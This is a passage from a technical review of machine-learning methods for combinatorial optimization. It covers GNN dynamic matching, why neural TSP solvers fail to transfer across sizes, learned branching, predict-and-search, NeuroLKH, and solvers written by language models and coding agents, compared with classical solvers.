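In many matching markets, participants on both sides come and go, and the planner can delay matching a possible pair. Okada, Noda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Optimal Dynamic Matching via Graph Neural Networks*, train a GNN to estimate how much the current pool of participants is worth if the planner waits. They prove that the planner only needs to decide immediately after someone arrives, leaves or changes status. In their model, the time until the next event doesn't depend on how long the planner has already waited, so a match worth making after five uneventful minutes was already worth making at the start of them.

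After each event, the program considers every possible pair and makes the best match if its value exceeds the resulting drop in the pool's estimated value. It repeats this until no single match is worthwhile. For a match worth 1, the program waits if removing the two participants would lower the pool's estimated value from 20.0 to 18.6, but makes the match if the estimate would fall only to 19.4. The network has three graph-convolution layers, sums the final node vectors to represent the whole pool, and learns from simulated events.

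In the first benchmark, 70% of arrivals are common participants who stay for a while, and 30% are rare ones who tend to leave soon. A match is worth 5 if it includes a rare participant and 1 otherwise. The second benchmark simulates kidney exchange. Each node is a patient with a willing but incompatible donor, and an edge connects two pairs that can swap donors. Okada and colleagues ran it once with patients leaving without warning and once with a reliable warning shortly before each departure. The scores below are scaled so that random immediate matching gets 0 and matching with perfect knowledge of the future gets 1.

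| Policy | Two types | Kidneys, no warning | Kidneys, reliable warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, matches at once | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Greedy with the best threshold | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Patient, waits for a warning | not tested | not tested | 0.40 |
| GNN | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Exact optimal policy | 0.61 | not feasible | not feasible |

In the two-type market, the network matched the optimal policy. It kept common participants in reserve for rare arrivals, but paired some of them with each other when the pool was full. The threshold rule never made these lower-value matches. The remaining gap to 1 comes from not knowing future arrivals, so no network could close it.

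In the kidney simulation, the GNN did no better than the greedy rule when patients left without warning, because waiting was too risky. With reliable warnings, it did only slightly better than the simple patient rule. Its advantage was clearest when only some departures came with a warning, where it did better than both rules. The patient rule lost many patients under these conditions and caught up with the greedy rule only when about 96% of at-risk patients gave a warning. This makes the GNN useful for a planner who doesn't know in advance which rule will suit the market.

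Okada and colleagues based their simulated patients on published data on blood types, donor ages and transplant outcomes. But they set the arrival rate and compatibility high enough to give the planner real choices, rather than copying a particular exchange programme. They allowed only swaps between two pairs, while real programmes can arrange longer cycles and chains. Replaying a programme's past arrivals and departures would show whether the advantage holds in a sparser pool. Okada and colleagues did not test a trained network on larger pools, so their results don't show whether a network trained on one pool size works on others.

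## Why transfer fails and what has been tried against it

Routing networks often produce much worse solutions when the number or layout of cities changes, and some scheduling and matching networks have similar trouble. Researchers have blamed graph statistics that change with size, narrow training data, the difficulty of labelling hard instances, and the networks' reliance on nearby nodes. The evidence is strongest for the changing statistics and the narrow data.

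### Statistics that change with size

In 2020, Joshi and colleagues trained networks on 20 to 50 cities and tested them on up to 200, changing one part of the network at a time. One experiment compared adding up the messages from a city's neighbours, averaging them, and taking the largest value at each position. The choice made no difference at the training sizes. On larger instances, averaging and taking the maximum did better than a network that processed each city separately, without a graph, while adding did worse than that network.

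The graph in this experiment linked each city to its nearest 20%, or about 10 neighbours at 50 cities and 40 at 200. If every neighbour sends the number 0.5, the sum rises from 5 to 20, while the average and the maximum stay at 0.5. With the sum, later layers therefore receive numbers far outside the range they handled in training. The sum transferred worst of the three, although in theory it can tell the most graphs apart.

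Normalization caused a similar problem. Standard batch normalization uses averages recorded during training, which don't fit larger graphs, and it did worse than no normalization. Recomputing the averages on each batch of test instances worked better, although each instance's tour then depends on the others in its batch. Joshi and colleagues call both this fix and maximum aggregation "temporary hacks".

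Sums that grow with the number of neighbours can't explain every failure. In Joshi and colleagues' 2019 network, the gates at each city add up to almost exactly 1, so the messages don't grow in this way, but the network still transferred badly. Its neighbour labels may partly explain this, because about 80% of pairs at 100 cities have the label for a distant pair, which never occurs in training on 20 cities.

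Joshi and colleagues also compared two ways of removing edges from the graph. One linked each city to a fixed number of neighbours, whatever the instance size. The other linked each city to a fixed percentage of the cities, which keeps the number of steps needed to cross the graph constant. Both made training faster, but only the fixed percentage gave better results than the complete graph on larger instances.

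Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues (2020), in *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, found that a constant number of neighbours did help on random graphs without coordinates. Their theory describes each node by its local pattern, which corresponds to its colour in the Weisfeiler-Leman test. If all nodes start out alike, the pattern after one round is the node's number of neighbours. They proved that a network with a few extra layers can produce any chosen output for each pattern. So if large graphs contain patterns that never occur in small ones, some weights give perfect results on the small graphs and arbitrarily bad results on the large ones.

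A network can count a graph's edges by adding up every node's number of neighbours and halving the total. Another network could do the same for nodes with up to 50 neighbours but output nonsense for nodes with more. If no node in the training graphs has more than 50 neighbours, the two networks give the same answers on those graphs and can't be told apart by them.

This proves that bad solutions exist, but not that training produces them. Yehudai and colleagues therefore trained networks to reproduce the output of a fixed network with random weights, which guaranteed that a solution valid at every size existed. The training graphs had 40 to 50 nodes, with a 30% chance of an edge between any two. The trained networks were almost perfect on new graphs of that size. On graphs of up to 150 nodes, the error grew when the chance of an edge stayed at 30%, but it grew much less when that chance was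 lowered to keep the average number of neighbours the same. Deeper networks transferred worse, probably because patterns that reach further are more varied.

Two differences may explain why a constant number of neighbours helped here but not in the TSP. Yehudai and colleagues' networks add up messages, while Joshi and colleagues seem to have used the maximum when they compared graphs, and the maximum depends little on the number of neighbours. Cities also have positions, so a fixed number of neighbours lie closer together as cities are added. In a unit square, a city's ten nearest neighbours lie within about 0.25 at 50 cities but 0.13 at 200, whereas the nearest 20% lie within about 0.25 at both sizes. Each way of thinning the graph therefore keeps either the number of neighbours or their distances roughly constant, but not both. The theory doesn't show which matters more for routing, because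 it assumes a finite set of node features and no edge features.

The constant percentage also gives up most of the memory savings from a sparse graph. At 10,000 cities, 20% means 2,000 neighbours per city.

### Narrow training data

Most routing networks train on evenly scattered cities, often with the same number of cities in every instance. Joshi and colleagues trained a network on instances of 20 to 50 cities. It stayed accurate across that range but did no better on larger instances than a network trained only on 50 cities. Only their network trained on 100 cities beat the farthest insertion heuristic at 200, and it did poorly on very small instances. Varying the training sizes therefore seems to help mainly within the range they cover.

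Varying the layout can help more. Retraining MatNet on road data removed most of its gap on road instances, and fine-tuning had a similar effect on library instances in the experiments described below.

### Do labels limit training to an easier problem?

Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020), in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, argue that supervised training can't cover an NP-hard problem. Their argument concerns yes-or-no questions, such as whether an instance has a tour under 100 km:

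1. Training needs a huge number of labelled instances, so the program that generates them has to run in polynomial time.
2. The program makes random choices. Anyone with a record of those choices can rerun it and check that it produces the same instance and label. The record is therefore a short proof that the label is correct.
3. For the program's own instances, both "yes" and "no" answers have proofs that a computer can check quickly. The task is thus in NP and also in coNP, the class of questions whose "no" answers have such proofs.
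4. Most researchers believe that NP and coNP are different. If they are, no problem that belongs to both is NP-hard.
5. The generated instances therefore form an easier problem than the original, and a network that solves them may fail on the rest.

A program can create a "yes" instance, where a short tour exists, by drawing a short tour and placing cities along it. To create a "no" instance, it has to include something that rules out a short tour. It might place two clusters of cities 60 km apart, so every tour is at least 120 km long. A network trained on these instances might learn only to recognize distant clusters.

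The argument is valid, but it explains few of the failures in routing. Concorde isn't a polynomial-time program, yet it labels random 100-city instances in a fraction of a second, so researchers working at that size don't need to restrict themselves to instances that are easy to label. Yehuda and colleagues accept that their result doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which needs no labels, but POMO and other networks trained that way also transfer badly. The generated problem may still be hard, since "easier" here only means not NP-hard. Many users also don't need the full problem solved, as in the Montreal example.

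Their experiment does show how a test set can hide a failure. They trained a recurrent network to decide whether the results of one database query always include those of another, which is an NP-complete problem. An exact solver labelled a small set of query pairs, and a program turned each pair into 99 more by making changes that preserve the label. The network was 94.2% accurate on new pairs produced the same way, but clearly less accurate on the complete set of 537 million short query pairs, and less accurate still on a balanced set of long ones. This is evidence against testing on data from the training generator, but the drop in accuracy may come from this way of multiplying examples rather than from the general limit in the proof.

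### Reliance on nearby nodes

Feng and colleagues used the Steiner tree problem to test whether GNNs learn global structure. The task is to connect a given set of nodes with the lowest total edge weight, passing through other nodes where that helps. They trained one GNN on Euclidean instances and another on non-Euclidean ones to predict which extra nodes the best solution uses, with labels from the exact solver SCIP-Jack. The Euclidean network quickly reached a high F1 score, which requires finding most of the right nodes while choosing few wrong ones, but the non-Euclidean network made no progress.

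Feng and colleagues studied only one problem, which is too little to support their conclusion that GNNs rely on locality and can't really capture global structure. Learning What to Defer, for example, clearly beat a greedy rule on random graphs that have no geometry. The labels could also have caused the failure. Some of the benchmark's non-Euclidean instances are hypercubes, where many nodes have identical surroundings and there may be many equally good solutions. If the training graphs were similar, the solver's choice among those solutions would be nearly impossible to predict.

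The experiment also measures learning rather than transfer, since each network was trained on the kind of instance it had to solve. Still, it suggests that success on maps is weak evidence that a network will succeed on graphs without distances. In the Euclidean TSP, relying on nearby nodes is often an advantage, and several remedies make networks rely on them more.

### Restricting choices and adding distances

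One approach is to restrict a step-by-step solver to the nearest unvisited cities when it chooses the next one, which keeps the number of options about the same at every instance size. Another is to give the network the distances directly. ICAM, for example, adds a function of distance to its attention weights.

Ba and colleagues tested solvers with each combination of these ideas on their TSP library instances. All four solvers chose greedily, and the gaps are averages over solved instances.

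| Solver | Only nearby cities | Distances as input | Under 1,000 cities | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10,000 or more | Solved, of 228 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEHD | no | no | 4.85% | 20.13% | 49.35% | 186 |
| ICAM | no | yes | 6.53% | 16.62% | 21.34% | 197 |
| INViT | yes | no | 7.93% | 12.08% | 11.52% | 220 |
| L2R | yes | yes | 5.89% | 9.22% | 8.52% | 228 |

The two solvers that consider only nearby cities did far better on large instances. Distances alone seem to have helped less. The solvers also differ in training and design, so we can't isolate the effect of either idea from the table.

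LEHD was the best of the four below 1,000 cities, which suggests that restricting the choices lowers quality somewhat on small instances. The restriction also rules out any long edge that the best tour needs. Using distances takes more memory if the network stores one for every pair of cities, and it doesn't prevent poor results on new layouts. On uniform instances of 1,000 cities, ICAM's gap was only 1.65%, though it could use augmentation there.

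### Splitting and rescaling

A large instance can also be cut into pieces of the size that the network knows. Fu, Qiu and Zha (2020), in *Generalize a Small Pre-trained Model to Arbitrarily Large TSP Instances*, trained a graph-convolutional network, in the loose sense, on 990,000 solved instances of one small size, m. To solve a larger instance, their program does the following:

1. Pick the city that has been in the fewest pieces so far, and form a new piece from it and its nearest neighbours, m cities in all.
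2. Shift and enlarge the piece until its longer side fills the unit square.
3. Run the network on the piece to get a small heat map.
4. Repeat until every city has been in a minimum number of pieces.
5. Average each edge's scores over all the pieces that contain it, and discard edges that score below 0.0001.

For example, if a piece extends from 0.42 to 0.52 along both axes, step 2 multiplies distances by ten and changes a coordinate of 0.45 to 0.30. This restores the range of coordinates and the typical spacing from training. Rescaling a whole instance restores only the range, because 10,000 cities in a unit square are still about ten times closer together than 100 cities.

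The method lets a small network produce heat maps for 10,000 cities without any large solved examples. However, once the search was tuned, the resulting ATT-GCN heat maps hardly improved on giving every edge the same score. Making a network run at a new size is therefore not enough to make its output useful.

Splitting also removes information about the rest of the map. The network scores each piece as if the tour had to close within it, but the real tour enters and leaves, so edges near the border may get misleading scores. Overlapping pieces should reduce this error. H-TSP, which builds a route for each piece and then joins the routes, had gaps of 6.7% at 1,000 uniformly distributed cities and 8.3% at 10,000 in Ba and colleagues' tests. L2R, which doesn't split the map, had smaller gaps at both sizes.

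### Purity Law training

Optimal tours have a regularity that barely depends on size or layout. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Purity Law for Generalizable Neural TSP Solvers*, define an edge's purity order as the number of other cities inside the circle that has the edge as its diameter. They calculated near-optimal tours with LKH-3 for 84 kinds of instance, with 20 to 1,000 cities and four types of layout. The share of tour edges with purity order k closely followed

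y(k) = 0.92 e^(−2.63k)

The circle is therefore empty for about 92% of the edges, contains one city for about 7%, and contains more than one for fewer than 1%. Liu and colleagues call this the Purity Law. The version published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, *Purity Law for Neural Routing Problem Solvers with Enhanced Generalizability* (2025), states it for routing problems in general.

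Their training method changes the REINFORCE gradient by multiplying the tour length L by a separate weight for each step:

Wₜ = 1 + Cₜ + δCₜ₊₁ + δ²Cₜ₊₂ + …

The cost C of a step is the purity order of the new edge, plus any increase in the average of the lowest purity orders still available to the unvisited cities. The discount δ makes later steps count less. With δ = 0.5 and costs of 2, 0 and 1 for the last three steps, the first of the three gets a weight of 1 + 2 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 = 3.25. Training therefore discourages edges that cut through crowded areas and choices that leave only such edges for later.

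Liu and colleagues trained three attention-based solvers with and without these weights. For networks trained on 100 cities, the weights reduced the gap by about 10% on average, in relative terms. INViT's gap fell from 7.51% to 6.25% on 10,000 uniformly distributed cities, and from 9.32% to 8.68% on TSPLIB instances with 1,001 to 5,000 cities. The gap of Kool and colleagues' network fell from 80.64% to 68.42% on 5,000 uniformly distributed cities, which is still too large for the network to be useful in practice.

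The method adds no time when solving, but it made some networks worse on small instances. For INViT trained on 50 cities, the gap on TSPLIB instances with up to 100 cities rose from 1.71% to 2.02%. Networks trained on 50 cities improved by only about 3% on average. Liu and colleagues adjusted the learning rates for the new method but kept the original ones for the old, so tuning may account for part of the gain. The definition also requires coordinates, so it doesn't directly apply to road networks where only travel times are known.

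### Varied data and fine-tuning

A more direct remedy is to train on instances that resemble the ones the solver will face. In *Bridging Synthetic and Real Routing Problems via LLM-Guided Instance Generation*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o3 language model write programs that generate such instances. They sorted TSPLIB maps into three groups: repeated patterns, evenly spaced or grid-like points, and local clusters. For each group, the model wrote several generators, then combined and revised the better ones. They scored each generator by briefly fine-tuning a solver on its output and measuring the solver's gap on real maps from that group.

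On the repeated-pattern maps, POMO's gap was 22.2% without fine-tuning, 19.8% after fine-tuning with a handwritten generator, and 16.5% after fine-tuning with the language model's generators. More than half of the improvement came from replacing the handwritten generator with the language model's.

Zhu and colleagues then fine-tuned POMO and LEHD for longer on generated instances of 100 cities, and finally on real TSPLIB instances with up to 500 cities. The table shows the gaps on 70 TSPLIB instances. For these results, LEHD builds each tour greedily, and POMO solves eight rotated or mirrored copies of each instance.

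| Fine-tuning | POMO, under 200 cities | POMO, 200 to 1,000 | POMO, 1,000 to 5,000 | LEHD, under 200 | LEHD, 200 to 1,000 | LEHD, 1,000 to 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.63% | 14.99% | 64.84% | 2.03% | 3.12% | 11.27% |
| Real instances only | 1.63% | 12.06% | 44.85% | 2.55% | 3.24% | 8.70% |
| Generated instances only | 1.10% | 11.14% | 43.06% | 1.97% | 2.35% | 6.08% |
| Generated, then real | 1.11% | 6.78% | 36.48% | 1.40% | 2.39% | 5.37% |

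Fine-tuning on real instances alone made LEHD slightly worse below 1,000 cities, perhaps because there were too few of them. Training POMO on generated instances of just 100 cities removed three quarters of its gap on small maps but only a third on the largest. This suggests that unfamiliar layouts caused most of the gap on small maps, while size remained a serious problem on large ones.

These results are somewhat optimistic, because Zhu and colleagues used 48 of the 70 instances to select the generators, and the table also includes the real instances used for fine-tuning. The extended version of the paper reports results for the 22 held-back instances separately. On these, POMO's average gap fell from 58.30% to 26.82%, and LEHD's from 5.52% to 2.21% with 50 rounds of rebuilding. On the five held-back maps with at most 124 cities, POMO's average gap fell from 12.6% to 1.3%. On the 17 with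 more than 1,300 cities, it fell from 72% to 34%, which is still worse than the nearest-neighbour rule usually achieves.

Rescaling also affected the results of Zhu and colleagues. They shifted each real map and divided both coordinates by the map's longer side, which preserves its shape. Other scalings, or no scaling, either prevented fine-tuning from converging or made the networks worse.

Fine-tuning gives up zero-shot transfer because it needs a sample of the target instances, and it can make the network specific to them. Supervised solvers such as LEHD also need good solutions for the new training data. The final fine-tuning took only about 40 minutes for LEHD and under seven hours for POMO, not counting the search for generators.

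Fine-tuning on larger instances takes more compute. Joshi and colleagues trained a network by reinforcement learning for 500 hours on 12.8 million instances of 200 cities. A network trained on 20 to 50 cities did better at 200, and fine-tuning it on 1.28 million instances of 200 cities improved it further, but farthest insertion still produced shorter tours than any of these networks.

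## Combining networks with classical solvers, and choosing a method

A network that transfers badly does less harm if a classical solver still produces the solution and uses the network's output only as guidance. In the assignment problem, for example, bad learned starting prices made the exact solver slower but never made its answer wrong. Networks and solvers can be combined in similar ways for NP-hard problems, but not all of these combinations keep the proof of optimality.

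### Learned branching

When a relaxation leaves several variables with fractional values, a branch-and-bound solver such as Gurobi or the open-source SCIP can branch on any of them. A poor choice doesn't affect the final answer, but it can make the search tree far larger.

For each candidate variable, strong branching solves the linear programs of both branches and measures how much the lower bound rises in each. Suppose the bound is 98, and branching on x would raise it to 98.5 in one branch and 103 in the other, while branching on y would raise it to 100 and 101. A common score multiplies the two increases, which gives 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 for x and 2 × 3 = 6 for y, so the solver branches on y. With 200 fractional variables, a single decision requires solving 400 linear programs. SCIP's default rule therefore uses strong branching only early on and then switches to estimates that take less computation.

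Gasse and colleagues, in *Exact Combinatorial Optimization with Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), trained a network to imitate strong branching at a much lower cost:

1. Run strong branching on 10,000 random instances of one problem and record 100,000 of its decisions.
2. Turn the solver's state at each decision into a variable–constraint graph.
3. Pass messages once from the variables to the constraints and once back.
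4. Score each variable with a small network, and use softmax to turn the candidates' scores into probabilities.
5. Train with the loss −log p, where p is the probability of the variable that strong branching chose.

The two message-passing steps are

cᵢ′ = f₁(cᵢ, Σⱼ g₁(cᵢ, vⱼ, eᵢⱼ))

vⱼ′ = f₂(vⱼ, Σᵢ g₂(cᵢ′, vⱼ, eᵢⱼ))

where c, v and e are the vectors of constraints, variables and edges, and each f and g is a small two-layer network. This is a graph convolution only in the loose sense. Adding messages transferred badly in the TSP experiments of Joshi and colleagues, but here it did better than averaging on large instances. A sum lets the network count how many constraints contain a variable, and a fixed rescaling keeps the sums in a suitable range.

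Reinforcement learning would have been very slow, because an untrained network produces enormous search trees. The table shows average solving times, first with SCIP's default rule and then with the network. The network was trained only on the smallest problem size. Runs that reached the one-hour limit count as one hour.

| Problem | Training size | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set covering | 9.0 → 6.6 s | 60 → 42 s | 1,677 → 1,490 s |
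| Combinatorial auctions | 2.7 → 1.9 s | 17 → 10 s | 136 → 114 s |
| Facility location | 26.6 → 22.1 s | 156 → 121 s | 632 → 563 s |
| Independent set | 8.8 → 6.4 s | 111 → 193 s | 2,046 → 2,024 s |

The network cut solving time by 11% to 41% on the first three problems, with the smallest reductions on the hard instances. On independent sets, the network finished only 29 of 100 hard runs, compared with 42 for the default rule, a difference that the times in the last column don't show. Gasse and colleagues restricted SCIP's cutting planes and turned off its restarts, so the reductions might be different with SCIP's full settings.

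The network has to be fast as well as accurate. Larger networks gave slightly smaller search trees but longer total times. *ML4CO* (2021) mentions a later method that reduces computing time by switching to a small ordinary network after the first node of the tree.

Feng and colleagues tested learned branching on facility-location instances with 1,000 facilities and 1,000 customers. It cut SCIP's primal gap from 6.50% to 3.22%, but Gurobi's gap was 0.00%. Gurobi typically took about five minutes, while SCIP with the network used almost the full hour. Someone who already has Gurobi would therefore gain nothing by switching to SCIP with this network.

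With 2,000 facilities and 2,000 customers, the gap was 55.35% for learned branching and 0.01% for Gurobi. Two other learned branching methods had exactly the same gap as the first, so SCIP may have spent the hour on work that comes before branching. The guarantee of optimality is of little use here because it applies only if the solver finishes.

Networks can also help with other decisions inside an exact solver. Kimiaei, Kungurtsev and Olimba (2025), in *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Exact Classical Solvers*, survey learned methods for choosing cutting planes, the next node to explore and the solver's settings.

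### Predicting part of the solution

A network can also predict the solution and leave the solver to correct it. In predict-and-search, a GNN reads the variable–constraint graph and gives each yes-or-no variable xᵢ a probability pᵢ of being 1. The solver then looks for the best solution near the prediction:

Σᵢ |xᵢ − pᵢ| ≤ Δ

For example, with 1,000 variables, Δ = 10 and predictions that are all exactly 0 or 1, the solver may change at most ten variables. That leaves about 3 × 10²³ combinations instead of 10³⁰¹. But the best solution may lie outside this region, so the solver can prove only that its answer is the best inside it. If the predictions are bad enough, the region may contain no valid solution.

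Pu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CoCo-MILP*, argue that ordinary message passing suits this task badly. Many constraints allow only one of several variables to be 1, such as a rule that only one van may take an order. Message passing tends to make the vectors of these competing variables more alike, when the network should separate them. Their layer therefore takes the average vector of the variables that share a constraint and subtracts a learned multiple of it from each one. If three variables hold 5, 4 and 3 and the multiple is 1, they become 1, 0 and −1. The loss also compares variables in pairs, which trains the network to score variables that should be 1 clearly higher than those that should be 0.

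The table shows gaps after 1,000 seconds, calculated from the average objective values. The reference is the best solution that Gurobi found in an hour on one processor thread.

| Problem | Gurobi alone | With earlier predict-and-search | With CoCo-MILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial auctions | 0.30% | 0.24% | 0.19% |
| Set covering | 0.13% | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| Item placement | 2.4% | 2.2% | 0.9% |
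| Workload apportionment | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.01% |

This is better evidence for networks than the improvement over SCIP, because Gurobi is a strong solver. In absolute terms, though, the gain is large only for item placement. (The paper's text says that CoCo-MILP fully matched the reference on the last two problems, but its own results show small gaps.)

CoCo-MILP beat Gurobi on four of five instances from the public MIPLIB collection and tied on the fifth. The earlier method did worse than plain Gurobi on three of the five, so restricting a strong solver to the wrong region can make its results worse.

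### Guiding a local search

Feng and colleagues left open whether networks can improve strong heuristics, as they do weak ones such as 2-opt. For the TSP, one of the best tests is to combine a network with LKH, which searches only about five promising edges per city.

LKH chooses these edges using 1-trees. A 1-tree joins all cities but one in a tree and connects the remaining city to the tree by two edges. Every tour is a 1-tree, so the shortest 1-tree is never longer than the shortest tour. LKH gives priority to edges that would add little length if forced into the shortest 1-tree.

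Before choosing the edges, LKH changes their lengths to make the shortest 1-tree more like a tour. It gives each city a penalty and adds the penalties of both end cities to each edge's length. Every tour has two edges at each city, so the penalties add the same amount to all tours and don't change their ranking. But a high penalty on a city with too many edges favors 1-trees with fewer edges there. LKH adjusts the penalties over many rounds, which takes a long time on large instances.

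Xin, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *NeuroLKH*, replaced both steps with one 30-layer graph network. It learns edge scores from Concorde's tours and learns the penalties πᵢ without labels, by minimizing

−(1/n) Σᵢ (dᵢ − 2) πᵢ

where dᵢ is the number of edges at city i in the shortest 1-tree. This raises the penalty of any city with more than two edges and lowers it for a city with only one. LKH then runs its usual search, using the five highest-scoring edges per city.

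NeuroLKH was trained on instances of 101 to 500 cities. In the time plain LKH needed for a single trial, NeuroLKH reached a gap of 0.008% at 500 cities, compared with 0.090% for LKH. At 5,000 cities, after less than a minute of fine-tuning, NeuroLKH's gap was 0.005% and LKH's was 0.123%. When LKH had time for 1,000 trials, both methods were within 0.005% of the best tours found.

Much of NeuroLKH's early lead comes from faster preparation. At 5,000 cities, LKH took about 39 seconds per instance to calculate its penalties, while the network ran in 0.2 seconds. A shorter penalty calculation would probably save LKH some of this time, as it did in the tests by Ba and colleagues. But NeuroLKH was still ahead when Xin and colleagues excluded preparation time for both solvers, so its edges or penalties must also be better.

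The results were less consistent on TSPLIB. On 24 instances that LKH doesn't always solve, NeuroLKH found the optimum in 6.1 of ten runs on average, compared with 3.8 for LKH. But it sometimes missed the optimum on 11 of 48 instances that LKH always solves, including maps where most cities lie along a few horizontal lines. Training on a mixture of uniform and clustered maps reduced the number of such instances from 11 to 5.

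Hudson, Malencia and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Neural Network Guided Local Search for the Traveling Salesperson Problem*, use a network to help a simpler search escape when it gets stuck. The network predicts each edge's regret, which is how much longer the best tour becomes if it has to include that edge. If the best tour is 100 km and the best tour with a certain edge is 103 km, the edge's regret is 3%. A heat map trained on optimal tours would treat that edge the same as one with a regret of 50%, because neither is in the optimal tour.

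When no small change shortens the tour, the search penalizes the edge with the highest value of

regret / (1 + number of earlier penalties)

and tries to remove it. Suppose two edges have regrets of 6% and 4%. The search penalizes the first edge, whose value then drops to 3%, so the second edge is next. This stops the search from attacking the same edge forever.

After 10 seconds per 100-city instance, this method had a gap of 0.705%, compared with 1.534% for the best of three other learned solvers. In a cleaner comparison, the same search had a gap of 1.757% when handwritten rules chose which edges to penalize and 0.698% when the network did. But LKH-3 reached a gap of 0.011% in 0.12 seconds, so the search was still much too weak to compete, even with the network.

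### Letting a language model write the solver

A language model can write the whole solver as ordinary code, or it can produce the solution itself. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) took the second approach in *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers*, using a specially trained model whose average gaps ranged from 1.03% to 8.20% on seven problems. Work on language models also overlaps with learned branching. *Harnessing LLMs with Direction-Scope Control for Combinatorial Solver Refinement* (2026) lists work in which language models discover branching rules or choose an exact solver's settings.

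FunSearch keeps several separate populations of programs. It repeatedly prompts a language model with a few good programs to generate a new one, runs the new program on test instances and keeps it if it scores well. It periodically replaces the weakest populations. ReEvo also evolves a population, but has the model compare earlier successes and failures and write advice for its next attempt.

Feng and colleagues ran both systems, as well as Self-Refine from the job-shop tests, for 64 rounds with OpenAI's o4-mini model and then gave the best program an hour per instance. These are some of the average primal gaps:

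| Test set | Classical solver | FunSearch | Self-Refine | ReEvo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent set, easy | 1.51% | 1.87% | 1.30% | 1.44% |
| CVRP, hard | 6.74% | 6.52% | 27.50% | 10.01% |
| TSP, easy | 0.03% | 6.79% | 6.29% | 5.65% |
| Dominating set, easy | 0.00% | 41.83% | 6.19% | 7.52% |
| Facility location, hard | 0.01% | 7.41% | 24.93% | 12.79% |

The machine-written programs narrowly won on two of these sets, although on the independent set problem the classical solver KaMIS typically used less than four minutes of the hour it was allowed. No method was reliably the best. Most programs combined well-known heuristics such as simulated annealing, and Feng and colleagues suspect that the model could not predict which of them would work well.

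Results from late 2026 are much stronger. Newer models work as coding agents, which write a program, run it, study the output and revise it for hours. Albrecht, Frazzon and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances*, gave this task to Claude Code, mainly using Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The agent could use open-source tools but no commercial solver.

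On a job shop with 100 jobs and 1,000 machines, an agent-written solver reached a makespan of 525,515. The previous best was 533,080, and no schedule can be shorter than 522,298. The same program, unchanged, improved the best known schedules for all ten instances of this family. With equal time on the same workstation, its makespans were 0.0% to 1.8% above the lower bounds, compared with 2.6% to 5.8% for the commercial solver CP Optimizer and 2.4% to 4.4% for Hexaly, also commercial.

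The agents also did well on flexible job shops. In 2026, an agent-written tabu search improved the best known schedules for 11 of the 32 unsolved instances in the Behnke–Geiger collection. Feng and colleagues had taken their easy set from the same collection, and on that set the programs by o4-mini had gaps of 5% to 7%, while CPLEX had 0.00%.

Albrecht and colleagues reported every run and had an independent program check every schedule, so luck or invalid schedules can't explain these results. But they chose problems where commercial solvers were often far from the lower bound, and the agent's instructions included a target makespan. On another set of instances, where robots carry jobs between machines but processing takes up most of the time, CP Optimizer was still better.

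*How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (2026) also found that coding agents beat the older evolutionary systems, including a version of ReEvo on a flow-shop problem, but still had difficulty improving the core search of mature solvers. On *ORAgentBench* (June 2026), a test of complete planning tasks, however, the best agent passed only 35.51% of the tasks, and agents produced valid solutions more often than good ones.

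### A guide to choosing

The table suggests where to start. In every case, a simple rule and a classical solver with the same time limit are worth testing too.

| Situation | Start with |
|---|---|
| A standard problem with a strong solver, and at least a few seconds to answer | The classical solver |
| A need for proof that the solution is optimal | An exact solver, perhaps with learned branching |
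| Many similar instances, and a good solver that is slightly too slow | A combination |
| Many similar instances, and an answer due in milliseconds | A learned solver |
| Unusual constraints, no specialized solver, and solutions that are easy to check | A general-purpose solver, then machine-written code |

When a decision must be made within a few milliseconds, the main alternatives to a learned solver are simple rules. When seconds or minutes are available, classical heuristics that stop early are also an option, and they are usually better than learned solvers on standard routing problems. A coding agent may need hours to write a solver, but the finished program can be fast.

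When new instances differ from the training data, performance usually drops less for a classical solver combined with a network than for a learned solver alone, especially if the network affects only the classical solver's speed. Code written by an AI agent can also be too specialized, so it needs testing on instances the agent never saw.

A network can add less as the available solver gets better. Price may also matter. IBM lists a developer subscription to CP Optimizer from US$320 per user per month, while the agents of Albrecht and colleagues used only free tools.

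A solver that uses learned branching can still prove its solution optimal, while predict-and-search and guided local search do not provide such a proof. A short program can check whether a machine-written solver's schedule is valid, but proving the schedule optimal also requires a correct lower bound, which is harder to check.

Training NeuroLKH took about four days on one GPU. At 5,000 cities, it saves about 39 seconds of preparation per instance, so the total time saved matches the training time after roughly 9,000 instances. At 100 cities, it saves only 0.017 seconds per instance, so this takes about 20 million instances. These figures exclude the time Concorde needed to label the training data and any benefit from better tours. By comparison, Albrecht and colleagues allowed their coding agent five hours for each run without human help.

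Evidence from daily operations would be more useful than any of these benchmarks. At least one commercial product uses learned components, Huawei's OptVerse AI Solver, whose design Pu and colleagues cite. There is also demand for fast approximate methods. Kimiaei and colleagues describe how Amazon has to assign millions of virtual machines to hundreds of thousands of servers, a problem far too large for exact solvers. Neither example shows how much a learned solver saves in practice.
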